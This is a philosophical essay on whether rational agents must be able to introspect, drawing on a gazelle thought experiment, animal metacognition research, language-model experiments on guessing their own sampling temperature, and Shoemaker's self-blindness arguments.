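# Introspection as a Test of Rationality in Animals and AI Systems

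## The question and the terms it uses

Introspection is a process by which an agent represents its own current mental states, as when a person notices that she is unsure of the date. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent must be capable of introspection to be rational. Aristotle, Aquinas, Descartes and Kant held that rationality sets human beings apart from other animals, and many contemporary philosophers agree, often because they think that only humans can examine their beliefs and ask what supports them. Comparative psychologists, who study behaviour and cognition across species, are much more willing to describe animals as rational. More recently, the dispute has spread to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which give fluent accounts of their own reasons when asked.

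In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) imagine a thirsty gazelle that arrives at a waterhole, looks around, detects no predators and forms the belief that it is safe to drink. When it hears a suspicious rustle in nearby bushes, it drops that belief, forms the opposite one and runs away. The gazelle seems to have done exactly what its evidence called for, but it need not have known that it had a belief or that it had changed one, since its attention may have been on the bushes throughout. If rationality requires self-knowledge, the gazelle has at best something that resembles rationality from the outside; otherwise, self-knowledge is a further accomplishment that the gazelle doesn't need in order to be rational.

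### What "rational" might mean

Some of this disagreement is about what "rational" means. To call a belief or action rational is to say it meets some standard, and people have quite different standards in mind.

On the economic notion, behaviour is rational when it maximises some goal. Starlings walk to food that is very close and fly to food further away, which roughly maximises their net energy gain. Chimpanzees behave similarly in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other accepts or rejects the offer. They take whatever they can get, with no apparent concern for fairness. Melis and Monsó object that this notion is far too permissive, because it requires only that information goes in and efficient behaviour comes out. One could apply it to a digestive system, and addicts who maximise their drug intake would count as perfectly rational.

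The biological notion excludes the addict by fixing the goal. Behaviour is rational if it is adaptive, meaning that it helps the organism survive and reproduce. But plants then qualify as well. Melis and Monsó treat biological rationality as a special case of the economic kind, which is reasonable if "economic" means only the efficient pursuit of a goal. Economists usually also require that choices be consistent with one another. On that stricter reading, behaviour can be rational in either sense without being rational in the other, as Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer point out in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* For example, an animal may benefit from occasionally trying a poorer source of food to check whether conditions have changed, even though this makes its choices look inconsistent (it seems to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A).

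Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" involves another notion of rationality. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone playing chess against a computer. The player could in principle predict its moves from its program or from the physics of its circuits, but the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for either to be practical. The player does better to ask what move would be most rational, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information the machine has. A player who predicts moves this way treats the computer as having beliefs and desires. Rationality here means, in Dennett's words, "nothing more than optimal design relative to a goal", and whether to adopt the stance is a practical decision. Dennett thinks it is misplaced to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs, because his definition of an intentional system doesn't require them.

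However, one can take the same stance towards a thermostat, which "believes" that the room is cold and "wants" it warmer. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, points out that an animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and that no single physiological explanation could credibly cover all of those episodes and nothing else. Describing them as attempts to get food therefore captures something they have in common that the physiology leaves out. In a simple thermostat, the same mechanism closes the switch every time, so talk of its beliefs adds very little. Bennett's point gives some reason to take the gazelle's beliefs more seriously than the thermostat's, but it does not establish whether the gazelle holds those beliefs for reasons.

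The dispute is about that last question. A philosopher can deny that gazelles are rational and still accept that they forage efficiently, that evolution has equipped them well, and that talking about what they want helps us predict them. Melis and Monsó explain the difference in terms of levels of explanation. We explain why someone caught a ball by mentioning what she saw and what she was trying to do. We can explain her individual muscle movements physiologically without mentioning either, and natural selection explains why she has the capacity at all. Economic, biological and Dennettian rationality can all apply to behaviour that could be fully explained without referring to the individual's own perspective. The contested kind of rationality applies to beliefs and actions that do belong to that perspective, and it depends on the agent's reasons for them.

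The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock reaches much the same conclusion by a different argument. According to Niederl's *Practical Animal Reasoning* (2021), Glock lists four conceptions of rationality: maximising the satisfaction of one's goals, being responsive to reasons, being able to draw inferences, and being able to justify oneself to others. He sets aside inference and justification because, unlike responsiveness to reasons, both seem to presuppose language, and a definition that excludes animals from the start cannot be used to find out whether they are rational.

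### Reasons, and responding to them

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of a belief or an action. The rustle in the bushes is a normative reason for the gazelle to believe that drinking is unsafe, and to run. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons, which are the considerations an agent acts on. In Derek Parfit's example, someone who jumps into a canal because of a false belief has a motivating reason to jump but no normative reason. If the canal is frozen and the jumper has not noticed, that fact is a normative reason not to jump, but it does not motivate the jumper.

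Judging rationality by reasons is difficult when an agent hasn't noticed some of the reasons that apply to it. *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons* (Safaei, 2024) discusses an example in which Bernard orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that looks and smells just like one. Bernard has a very strong reason not to drink it, but it would be odd to call him irrational for drinking it. Those who explain rationality as responsiveness to reasons therefore usually count only the reasons an agent possesses, and possessing a reason requires at least some awareness of the relevant facts. By that standard, a gazelle that keeps drinking while a silent lion lies out of sight is unlucky rather than irrational.

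Safaei doubts that responding to possessed reasons is all there is to rationality. According to a rival view, structuralism, rationality is fundamentally a matter of coherence, such as not holding contradictory beliefs or intending the necessary means to one's ends. The gazelle also does reasonably well by this standard, since it gives up the old belief when it forms the new one. The two views differ mainly over agents who can judge what they ought to do and then fail to do it, and it is far from obvious that gazelles can do this.

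An agent can also do what the reasons favour without doing it because of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she does so because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her action conforms to the good reason but does not respond to it. Similarly, a gazelle that bolted at random moments, and happened to bolt just as the bush rustled, would only be conforming. To tell whether a gazelle is responding to the rustle or only conforming, we need to know what it would have done if the bush had stayed quiet.

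It is harder to say exactly what responding to a reason adds to conforming to it. Safaei argues that an agent can be motivated by the fact that favours an action without responding to it as a reason, using Kant's example of a shopkeeper who wants a reputation for honesty. The shopkeeper carefully works out which prices are fair and charges them because they are fair, but only for the sake of the business. The fairness of the prices motivates him, but he does not seem to respond to it as the moral reason it is. Safaei favours Errol Lord's proposal that an action responds to a reason when it manifests the agent's know-how, a competence in using facts of that sort as the reasons they are. This competence does not require believing that one has a reason. Safaei notes that most children can act well for good reasons, though they lack the concept of a normative reason.

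Responsiveness to reasons can be unreflective or reflective. In unreflective responsiveness, reasons guide the agent although the agent does not represent them as reasons. Melis and Monsó's example is the gazelle, which is sensitive to its evidence but does not scrutinise it. In reflective responsiveness, the agent identifies something as a reason, assesses it, and lets that assessment guide what it believes or does. Their example is Bill, who believes that a planned railway strike will not go ahead. When asked why, he says he heard on the radio that the workers' demands have been met. Bill sees that this news, unlike a weather forecast, bears on the question, and he understands that it makes a strike much less likely. Some philosophers hold that only reflective responsiveness counts as rationality.

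Reflection need not be introspection. Bill's answer does involve introspection, because "I believe this because of that" is a thought about one of his own beliefs. But someone who judges that a radio station is a poor source of news is thinking about the station. Melis and Monsó argue that an agent could assess its evidence in this way without having any thoughts about its own thoughts. According to Niederl, Glock makes a related point about reasons in general. If the reason for taking an umbrella is the rain, and not one's belief that it is raining, then an agent can be aware of its reasons by being aware of its surroundings.

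### Language models

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The program converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer transforms the vectors using weights, which are numbers set during training. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models used in ChatGPT, has 175 billion such parameters, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). The vectors that the layers produce are the model's internal activations, which *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) calls "hidden states". Activations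 change with every text the model processes, whereas the weights ordinarily stay fixed after training. Fine-tuning is additional training that adjusts the weights to change how the model behaves. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to predict the next token, but on a much smaller and better set of texts.

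Researchers can read and alter a model's activations, so they can compare what the model reports about itself with what is going on inside it. Whether an accurate report would amount to introspection depends on what else introspection involves. Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *Introspective Machines* that language models may have real introspection and may even be better at it than humans. *Missing the Subject* argues that the "lightweight" definition behind some tests of language models does not identify a distinct ability.

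### Four claims about introspection

The statement that rationality can be assessed through introspection could mean at least four things: that introspection is necessary for rationality, that it is sufficient, that it is evidence of rationality, or that an agent's self-reports can be used to find out its reasons. One can accept some of these claims and reject others.

One question is whether introspection is necessary for responding to reasons. Safaei imagines a scientist who controls a person's beliefs so that she never forms one about what she ought to do. It seems plausible that she could still do what she has reason to do, such as pulling a child out of the path of a car. If the scientist also blocked every belief about her own mental states, the approaching car would still seem to be her reason. If that is right, introspection is not necessary for responding to reasons, although it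 might still be good evidence that someone does so. Philosophers who accept a reflection requirement will reply that she no longer acts as a rational agent in the full sense, so the example does not settle the question.

A different sort of agent shows that introspection is not sufficient for rationality. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios and sees nothing good about doing so. Suppose he also has perfect introspection, and can tell us at any moment that he has the urge and how strong it is. He still does not seem to be turning on radios for a reason.

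Evidence is a weaker relation than either of these. A fever is evidence of infection, although some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. Melis and Monsó cite experiments in which rhesus macaques declined memory tests when they could not remember the relevant information. If the monkeys did so by detecting the state of their own memories, that would be some evidence that they manage their beliefs sensibly in general. But a monkey that never declined a test might still revise its beliefs well in response to new evidence, and one that always declined at the right moment might do very badly at other things.

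The claim about self-reports concerns how an observer might discover an agent's reasons, and it can fail even when the agent's introspection is accurate. If a journalist asks the corrupt Chancellor why she introduced the tax, she will presumably talk about child obesity, because she knows her real reason and has a strong incentive to hide it. An accurate report also need not reveal a good reason. Shakespeare's Othello could truthfully say that he killed Desdemona because she had been unfaithful, since that is the consideration that moved him, but she had not been unfaithful, so he had no such reason to kill her. The gazelle makes no reports, so anyone who wants to know its reasons has to vary what it sees and hears at the waterhole and watch what it does.

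## What counts as introspection in an animal or a machine

Philosophers and scientists disagree about what introspection requires beyond representing one's own current mental states, and the choice of definition can determine whether an animal or machine counts as introspecting before anyone runs an experiment. Under some definitions, a macaque that declines a memory test would need very little to qualify. Others require a special way of finding out about one's own conscious states, which some philosophers doubt even humans have.

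### A liberal definition

Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, offer a deliberately permissive definition, under which a system introspects whenever it represents its own current mental states and can use the information for online behavioural control, or regulating what it is doing now. For example, a person who notices a strong urge to start an argument can leave the room. The information only has to be available for such use, so someone who gains it by meditating is introspecting even if they never act on it.

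The system must represent states that are in fact mental, but it need not represent them as mental. An animal could sort its mental states into kinds, and act differently on each, with no idea that it had a mind. Philosophers disagree about how we learn about our own mental states. Some think an inner sense scans them. Others think that we find out whether we believe it is raining by considering whether it is raining, or that we interpret ourselves using the same everyday psychology (our "theory of mind") that we use on other people. Kammerer and Frankish count all of these as introspection. They exclude a scientist who works out her own mental states from brain scans or behavioural data, because with present technology she usually could not use the results for online control.

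Kammerer and Frankish aim to map the forms that introspection could take in any mind. They imagine engineers adding an introspective device to a creature that has perceptions, beliefs and desires but no way of representing them. The device could be direct or indirect. A mercury thermometer responds to temperature directly, whereas the pixels of a weather app depend on it through a long series of steps. The device's output could be conceptual, like a belief, or nonconceptual, like a sensation. The device could be flexible, so that training and attention change how it works, or as inflexible as the parts of the visual system that keep producing an illusion after we know it is one. Theories of human introspection cover some combinations of these features but not others. To illustrate one that no theory covers, Kammerer and Frankish imagine people who cannot detect their emotions from within,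 but whose brains monitor their raised voices and other people's frightened reactions, and give them a visual sensation of red when they are angry.

Introspective devices could also differ in which states they distinguish. Humans can't introspect how much energy a thought uses or exactly when they acquired a belief, but another kind of mind might do both easily. A mind could have one device or many uncoordinated ones. Machines vulnerable to hacking might benefit from several independent monitors on the same process.

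It is not always clear whether a real mechanism of introspection is direct or indirect. Dołęga, in *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, tries to classify a model in which an experience, such as a pain, produces an internal response of some strength, and the person judges whether the response is strong enough to count as pain. The response depends quite directly on the experience, but setting the threshold looks more like an inference. Whether the model counts as direct or indirect therefore depends on which component one thinks is more important.

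### Stoljar's objection

In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, Stoljar argues that Kammerer and Frankish's project has no proper subject matter. He compares it to a "science of Tuesdays", Jerry Fodor's phrase. Many things happen on Tuesdays, but learning about a hundred of them would tell us nothing about the next one. Stoljar also defines "bistrospection" as a process by which a cognitive system represents local restaurants in a way that lets it use the information for online behavioural control. Looking up nearby restaurants on a phone counts. So does the thinking of aliens who land in front of a restaurant called Flavours of India and mistake it for a rival group's fuel cache, because what they represent is in fact a restaurant. These cases do not form a natural class, and Stoljar thinks the cases covered by Kammerer and Frankish's definition of introspection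 don't either.

One possible reply is that mental states, unlike restaurants, drive the system's own behaviour, so a system that represents its mental states can sometimes counteract them, as the person who leaves the room does. The cases would then have a common function. But this reply also makes it harder to exclude the scientist. Stoljar imagines someone like Jonas Salk, who tested his polio vaccine on himself, inferring his own unconscious mental states from behavioural evidence and acting on what he finds. This seems to fit the definition, and it is odd for a project about all possible minds to exclude it because of the current state of technology.

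*Missing the Subject* raises a similar worry with the example of a smart heating system, whose thermostats monitor every room, adjust themselves and send reports to the owner's phone. Kammerer and Frankish can answer that room temperatures are not mental states. But they don't require a system to represent its states as mental, so the same monitoring process could count as introspection in one system but not in another.

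Stoljar's own definition keeps most of their wording and adds two restrictions. Introspection must be a distinctive process, and its targets must be conscious mental states. A process is distinctive if it differs from the kinds of perception and inference we use to find out about other people's conscious states. This excludes both the scientist and theory of mind applied to oneself. Stoljar remarks that calling theory of mind "introspection" when someone directs it at himself does not identify a new object of inquiry, just as calling it "quatrospection" when someone directs it at the singer Suzi Quatro would not.

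The narrower definition, which is restricted to conscious states, seems to leave out long-term memories and beliefs that are not currently active, which Kammerer and Frankish include. A macaque checking whether it still remembers something may be detecting such a state. The narrower definition also leaves open whether humans introspect, since Gilbert Ryle, for one, denied that we have any such distinctive capacity. Stoljar, whose own theory makes introspection a requirement of rationality, does not see this as an objection, because a definition can be clear even if we have yet to find out whether anything satisfies it.

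### Applying the definition to animals

Animals can't describe their mental states, but Browning and Veit, in *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs*, think animals can sometimes report them. A few apes, parrots and dogs have learned symbols, some of which seem to stand for their own desires. Animals can also report without symbols. Researchers trained pigs to press a lever when they felt anxious, and the pigs did so whether the cause was a drug, an unfamiliar object or an expected electric shock. Since these causes have little in common outside the pig, the lever-pressing probably depended on something inside it, although that might have been a racing heart rather than the anxiety itself. Less directly, an animal's decision to continue or give up a task may reflect its confidence.

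No single test of this kind can exclude every simpler explanation, so Browning and Veit recommend combining independent tests that rely on different senses and background assumptions. They also suggest asking how introspection would benefit a particular species, because complex cognition requires substantial resources and many animals may not need it. One can ask the same about a machine, given what its designers built it to do. However, a machine that does as well as humans on a test of introspection may use a completely different process.

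Englund and Beran, in *Studies of Primate Metacognition*, divide Kammerer and Frankish's definition into three conditions: the process targets current mental states, represents them, and makes the information available for controlling behaviour. They think research on monkeys and apes already shows that the first and third are met, and they are agnostic about the second. They count work on self-control among the strongest evidence. In a 2007 experiment by Evans and Beran, food slowly accumulated in front of chimpanzees, who could take it at any time but would then get no more. They held out longer when they had toys. That might only show that toys are distracting, so the researchers added a condition in which the food piled up out of reach and the chimpanzees had no temptation to resist. Three of the four played with the toys more when the food was within reach, as if they knew they might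 give in. This is suggestive, but there were only four animals, and food within reach may simply make a chimpanzee more restless.

"Two out of three" also overstates the result, because the conditions are not independent. If a chimpanzee does not represent its impulsiveness at all, it has no representation that could target a current mental state, so the first condition fails along with the second. Englund and Beran's doubts are mostly about whether animals represent their mental states *as* mental states. They recognise that Kammerer and Frankish's liberal definition doesn't require this, and are willing to call the processes introspective on that definition. They expect the simplest form of introspection to be direct and nonconceptual, as when a state of unease directly causes a feeling of uncertainty. Kammerer and Frankish are more cautious about the same research, and say it remains unclear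 whether animals represent features of their own minds.

The evidence is thinner still for octopuses and cuttlefish. Mather (2023), in *Can We Use the Study of Introspection to Assess Decision-Making*, looks for behaviour in which the link between stimulus and response is looser than in a reflex. Cuttlefish will delay gratification, and octopuses carry coconut shells to use later as shelter. Mather concludes that such cases suggest where introspection might occur but reveal little about the process. Even that conclusion may be too strong, because an octopus could plan for a future shelter by representing the shelter and the sea floor, without representing its own intention.

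### A language model guesses its own temperature

Language models can talk about themselves just by imitating the many human descriptions of thoughts and feelings in their training data. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) therefore propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection. To count as introspective, a self-report must accurately describe a state or mechanism inside the model that helped cause the report.

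In their example of failure, Google's language model Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described how it had written the poem. Gemini claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Most plausibly, it was imitating what human writers say about their work.

Their example of success involves sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the program divides these scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 0, the program selects the higher-scoring one about 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 79% of the time at 1.5. Because the program applies the temperature after the network has calculated the scores, the temperature can affect the model's later activations only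 through the tokens that the program selects.

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes it took the question to be about body temperature. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". It was sometimes wrong. After a dull high-temperature sentence about the habitat of montane elephants, it answered "low". When it was right, the temperature had affected the style of the sentence, and the model had reasoned from that style to a correct report. Comșa and Shanahan consider this a minimal but genuine case of introspection.

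Comșa and Shanahan regard a model's inference about its temperature from its own sentence as being in line with Kammerer and Frankish's definition, but it fits poorly. Temperature is a setting of the program that picks tokens, and it is hard to see how it could be a mental state. Comșa and Shanahan write "internal" instead of "mental" to avoid implying consciousness, but that word also covers many states that nobody would call mental. Stoljar's definition excludes the example because temperature is not a conscious state and because anyone could make the same inference from another model's sentence.

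In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that the lightweight definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she then says she has a fever, her report is accurate and the fever caused it, but she has not introspected. They propose that introspection in AI requires privileged access to internal states. The system must learn about these states through a process that is more reliable than any process a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with equal or less computation.

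An outsider can estimate temperature from text. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) describes running the text through a language model, recording the scores for every possible token at each step, and solving an equation for the temperature given the tokens that actually appear. The estimate depends on which model supplies the scores, so a model might be better at judging its own text, because its own scores produced it. However, an outsider with a copy of the model would have the same advantage.

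Song and colleagues ran two experiments on four models, two from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and two versions of Gemini. In the first, they asked each model to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft) and to judge whether its temperature was high or low. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. Every model nearly always called its temperature high after writing a crazy sentence and low after writing a factual one, whatever the temperature was. A correct answer of "high" after a crazy sentence is therefore weak evidence even of lightweight introspection, because the model would probably have given the same answer at a low temperature.

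In the second experiment, the models judged the temperature of sentences written at clearly low or clearly high settings. Sometimes a model judged a sentence it had just written, and sometimes it was given a sentence written by itself or another model, along with a description of the prompt. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models did no better on their own temperature than on that of other models. A single short sentence contains very little evidence about temperature, so the task was hard, and today's models are much more capable than these ones from mid-2025. But even a stronger model that guessed correctly would meet Song and colleagues' standard only if it judged itself better than an equally capable outsider could.

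### "Is it me?"

*Missing the Subject* makes a different objection to the temperature example. I can be wrong about whether I am hungry, perhaps because I am really anxious. But if I judge that I'm hungry in the usual way, it doesn't seem to make sense to think that someone is hungry but it might not be me. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification, and Sydney Shoemaker took it to be essential to introspection. Someone who reads a muddled paragraph she wrote yesterday and concludes that its author was anxious has no such immunity, because she could have picked up another person's paragraph by mistake. The model that judges its temperature from a sentence also lacks this immunity, because the sentence is public and the model could make the same judgement about text from any source.

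The paper suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than that of other models. Song and colleagues' second experiment did this and found no difference, which supports the objection in this case. It is much less clear that the objection applies to language models in general. In concept injection, researchers alter a model's activations directly and ask whether it notices anything, so a correct answer need not rely on text that might have come from another system.

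*Missing the Subject* also argues that language models lack a subject that persists through a conversation, because each step is a separate processing event and only the written record connects the steps. If so, the models could not introspect by any method, but the paper acknowledges that some people will think a subject could exist for a single step and introspect during it.

Other recent definitions also cast doubt on the temperature example. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without that influence passing through the model's own output. This excludes the elephant sentence. The paper also requires the model to represent the state before reporting it. A model stimulated to say "love" may begin "I am thinking about" and finish the sentence with that word, having recognised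 nothing about itself beforehand. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), agree that privileged access is not enough. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold, and it could be very reliable without representing the model's state as altered. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) stays closer to Comșa and Shanahan. It reserves the word "introspection" for self-reports that are both faithful, meaning that they match how the model behaves, and grounded, meaning that the process they describe causes them. Models that guess their temperature at chance level fail the first requirement.

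Models may still have privileged access to other facts about themselves. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as a model's internal reasoning about its own policy, roughly its dispositions to respond in certain ways, and reports that frontier models have privileged access to their policies. Temperature may have been a poor test case because it affects the network only through the generated text.

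### What depends on the definition

A liberal definition is good enough for finding out whether an animal manages its beliefs sensibly. If a macaque skips a test or looks for more information because it is uncertain, it doesn't much matter whether a psychologist with the right equipment could have detected the uncertainty just as easily. That comparison with an outside observer is very important, however, to someone deciding whether to rely on a language model's account of itself. As Song and colleagues point out, if the model has only the evidence that an outside evaluator has, asking it is no different in practice from asking the evaluator.

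Their definition works less well outside that setting because it makes introspection depend on what outsiders can do. If someone invented a cheap scanner that detected people's moods more reliably than they could themselves, people would no longer count as introspecting their moods, although nothing in their minds would have changed. Song and colleagues say they want to capture what matters in practice for AI, not every intuition about extreme cases, which is reasonable. But whether an agent is rational presumably does not depend on which scanners exist, so a philosopher who thinks rationality requires introspection needs another definition.

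Strict definitions of introspection also apply to humans. People often work out why they are irritable by thinking about how they have been behaving, much as a friend would. A definition that excludes this kind of inference in a model must also exclude it in a person, and anyone who makes introspection a condition of rationality should apply the same standard to both.

The definitions also differ over consciousness. Stoljar defines introspection as being about conscious states, while Comșa and Shanahan set consciousness aside. Kammerer and Frankish consider an argument that introspection requires genuine mental states, that genuine mental states require conscious experience, and that introspection must present conscious experiences as they really are. They reject the second and third steps. They add that anyone who accepts the argument can instead study "introspection*", the same process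 in a system whose states work like mental states but involve no experience.

A further question is whether introspection must itself be conscious. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* imagines a person with "introspective blindsight", who can very reliably guess the answers to questions about her own mind. Suppose she guesses that she is unsure whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and checks a field guide before eating it. Her guess has improved her conduct in the way that a conscious feeling of doubt would have. If introspection matters because it helps agents correct their beliefs and control their actions, it is hard to see why it would have to be conscious. The question matters more to someone who hopes to use introspective reports as evidence that an animal or a machine is conscious, because accurate reports from a system with introspective blindsight would not show that its introspection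 was conscious.

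## Whether a rational agent must know its own mind

Some philosophers think the ability to introspect is part of rationality. Sydney Shoemaker argued that a rational person who understands what beliefs and pains are must be able to recognise her own. Stoljar has since proposed that rationality requires us to introspect, much as it requires us to avoid contradicting ourselves. If either is right, a complete lack of introspection could count against an agent's rationality.

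### Self-blindness

A blind person can be as intelligent and rational as anyone else, and can learn a lot about colours from books and conversation. Shoemaker imagines a similar condition called self-blindness. A self-blind man has the concepts of belief, desire and pain, and he reasons as well as a normal person. But he has no first-person access to his mind, so he can find out about his mental states only as other people would, by observing his behaviour or studying his brain. Merely being unaware of some of one's beliefs, as everyone sometimes is, does not count as self-blindness.

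Shoemaker introduced the idea to attack the view that we know our minds by an inner sense. David Armstrong, for example, thought that introspection was a "self-scanning process" in the brain. People can lose a sense without becoming any less rational, so if introspection were a sense, a rational person could presumably lose it and stay rational. Shoemaker argued that this is impossible. He sums up the result in *The phenomenal character of experience* (Shoemaker, 1994) by saying that being accessible to introspection is part of the essence of various kinds of mental states.

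One of Shoemaker's arguments is about pain. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) explains that he took pain to be defined partly by the behaviour it makes rational, such as taking aspirin, and held that taking aspirin is rational only if one is aware of the pain. This is plausible for aspirin, which people normally take because they think it will relieve a pain they know they have. But as the same entry notes elsewhere, an itch can be a reason to scratch even if one has no further awareness of the itch. Similarly, a dog with a sore leg may have reason to keep its weight off the leg even if it has no further awareness of the soreness.

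### The argument from Moore's paradox

Shoemaker's best-known argument is about belief and starts from a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed. It would be absurd for me to say "It is raining but I don't believe it is", yet the sentence is not a contradiction. If I am in a windowless room, it could easily be raining without my believing it, and someone else could sensibly say so about me. Moore's paradox is the problem of explaining why I can't sensibly assert something about myself that may well be true.

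One might expect a self-blind man, whom Shoemaker calls George, to say this kind of thing quite often. He can see the rain through the window, but he may have no behavioural evidence that he believes it is raining. Shoemaker argues that George would never give himself away like this. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, set out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. George has the concept of belief and reasons normally, so he recognises that "It is raining but I don't believe it is" is a paradoxical thing to say.
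2. Because he is rational, he avoids saying it.
3. He also recognises that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe that it's raining?" as to "Is it raining?"
4. If he continues to reason in this way, nothing he says or does will distinguish him from someone with ordinary self-knowledge.
5. But if self-blind people behave just like everyone else, we cannot be sure that we are not all self-blind.
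6. It is better to conclude that George was never self-blind, and that self-blindness is impossible.

The fourth step is open to doubt. Suppose George's cat has come in soaking wet and the forecast was for rain, but George notices himself leaving without an umbrella and carrying important papers that rain would ruin. His evidence about the weather suggests that it is raining, and his evidence about himself suggests that he doesn't believe it. He should then be puzzled in a way that normal people are not. Shoemaker replied that George has overlooked the fact that having strong evidence of rain is itself evidence that he believes it is raining. But Byrne and Paul point out that to have that evidence, George must at least believe that the cat came in wet. If he can take into account what evidence he has, he already knows something about what he believes, which a self-blind man is supposed to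 learn only by watching himself.

Even if George's behaviour were completely normal, he might only be good at faking self-knowledge. Byrne and Paul compare him to people with red-green colour blindness, who use other cues to apply the words "red" and "green" so successfully that many don't realise they are colour-blind, and nobody discovered the condition until 1798. In *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, Parrott (2017) defends Shoemaker against the related charge that he simply infers a mental capacity from outward behaviour. On Parrott's reading, Shoemaker argues that George can reason from what he takes to be true to all the actions that would be appropriate if it were true, and that in many situations these include saying what he believes.

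That defence makes the third step especially important, where George finds out whether he believes that it is raining by considering whether it is raining. Gareth Evans thought that we all answer questions about our beliefs this way. If so, George can know what he believes without scanning his mind or watching himself, and calling him self-blind would be misleading. But Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, argues that Shoemaker conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness. In her view, third-person evidence that Shoemaker overlooked is enough to explain why George would avoid Moore's sentence, so he could know his beliefs without being able to introspect them. The argument therefore gives some reason to think that a rational agent with the concept of belief will usually be able to say what it believes, but much less reason to think that it must have a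 special faculty for finding out.

### The argument from revising beliefs

Shoemaker also argued that rational agents need self-knowledge to keep their beliefs consistent. Suppose Ana believes her train leaves at nine, and then sees a departure board that lists it at half past eight. If she is rational, she will change her mind about the train or doubt the board. The MIT seminar handout *Rationalism* (2015) reconstructs the argument in two premises. The first is that a creature with normal human rationality revises its attitudes in response to new experiences, in a way that makes them more consistent and coherent. The second is that it has to know what its attitudes are in order to eliminate inconsistencies rationally. The conclusion is that no such creature could be self-blind.

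The obvious objection to the second premise is that Ana's brain could replace the old departure time with the new one automatically, without her thinking about what she believed. Shoemaker replied that even if this often happens, people also do things on purpose to resolve inconsistencies, such as doing further experiments, and that only beliefs about their own beliefs could make sense of such behaviour. On this view, if Ana goes to the ticket office to ask, she does so because she realises that two of her beliefs conflict.

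This does not seem to be the only explanation. Ana might go to the ticket office because she thinks the board could be wrong and the staff will know when the train leaves, and those thoughts are about boards, staff and trains rather than her own beliefs. Other kinds of behaviour fit Shoemaker's reply better. Someone who writes down her political opinions to see whether they are consistent, or asks a friend to tell her when she is being biased, must think of herself as having opinions. So the reply shows that some of the ways people revise their beliefs depend on self-knowledge, but a creature could revise its beliefs sensibly throughout its life without using any of them.

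Stoljar also rejects the second premise, although he agrees with Shoemaker that self-blindness is impossible. He denies that obeying the other rules of rationality requires introspective knowledge, and he cites Richard Moran as also finding the argument implausible. If he is right, the gazelle at the waterhole can avoid a contradiction by giving up its belief that drinking is safe, without knowing that it had the belief. In that case, an argument that rational agents must introspect needs some other basis.

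### Stoljar's introspection principle

In *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection*, Stoljar makes introspection a requirement of rationality in its own right. He starts from the idea that certain mental states go together in a rational agent. Rational agents typically avoid obviously inconsistent beliefs, do what they think will satisfy their desires, and believe what they perceive. If a rational agent sees a fox in front of her, she will typically believe that there is a fox there. Stoljar adds that if she sees the fox consciously, she will typically also believe that she sees it. This applies his introspection principle: if you are in a conscious state, you should believe that you are, other things being equal and given certain background conditions.

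He gives three background conditions:

- The agent has an interest in whether she is in the state, so that it matters to her in some way.
- She is psychologically capable of forming the belief that she is in it.
- She has no evidence, or at least no overwhelming evidence, that she is not in it.

A driver watching a cyclist swerve may have no interest in the fact that she is having a visual experience, in which case the principle does not require her to form a belief about it. The phrase "other things being equal" allows further exceptions. For example, someone looking at a thousand-sided figure need not believe that she is seeing a thousand-sided figure, because she cannot tell by introspection whether it has a thousand sides or a thousand and one.

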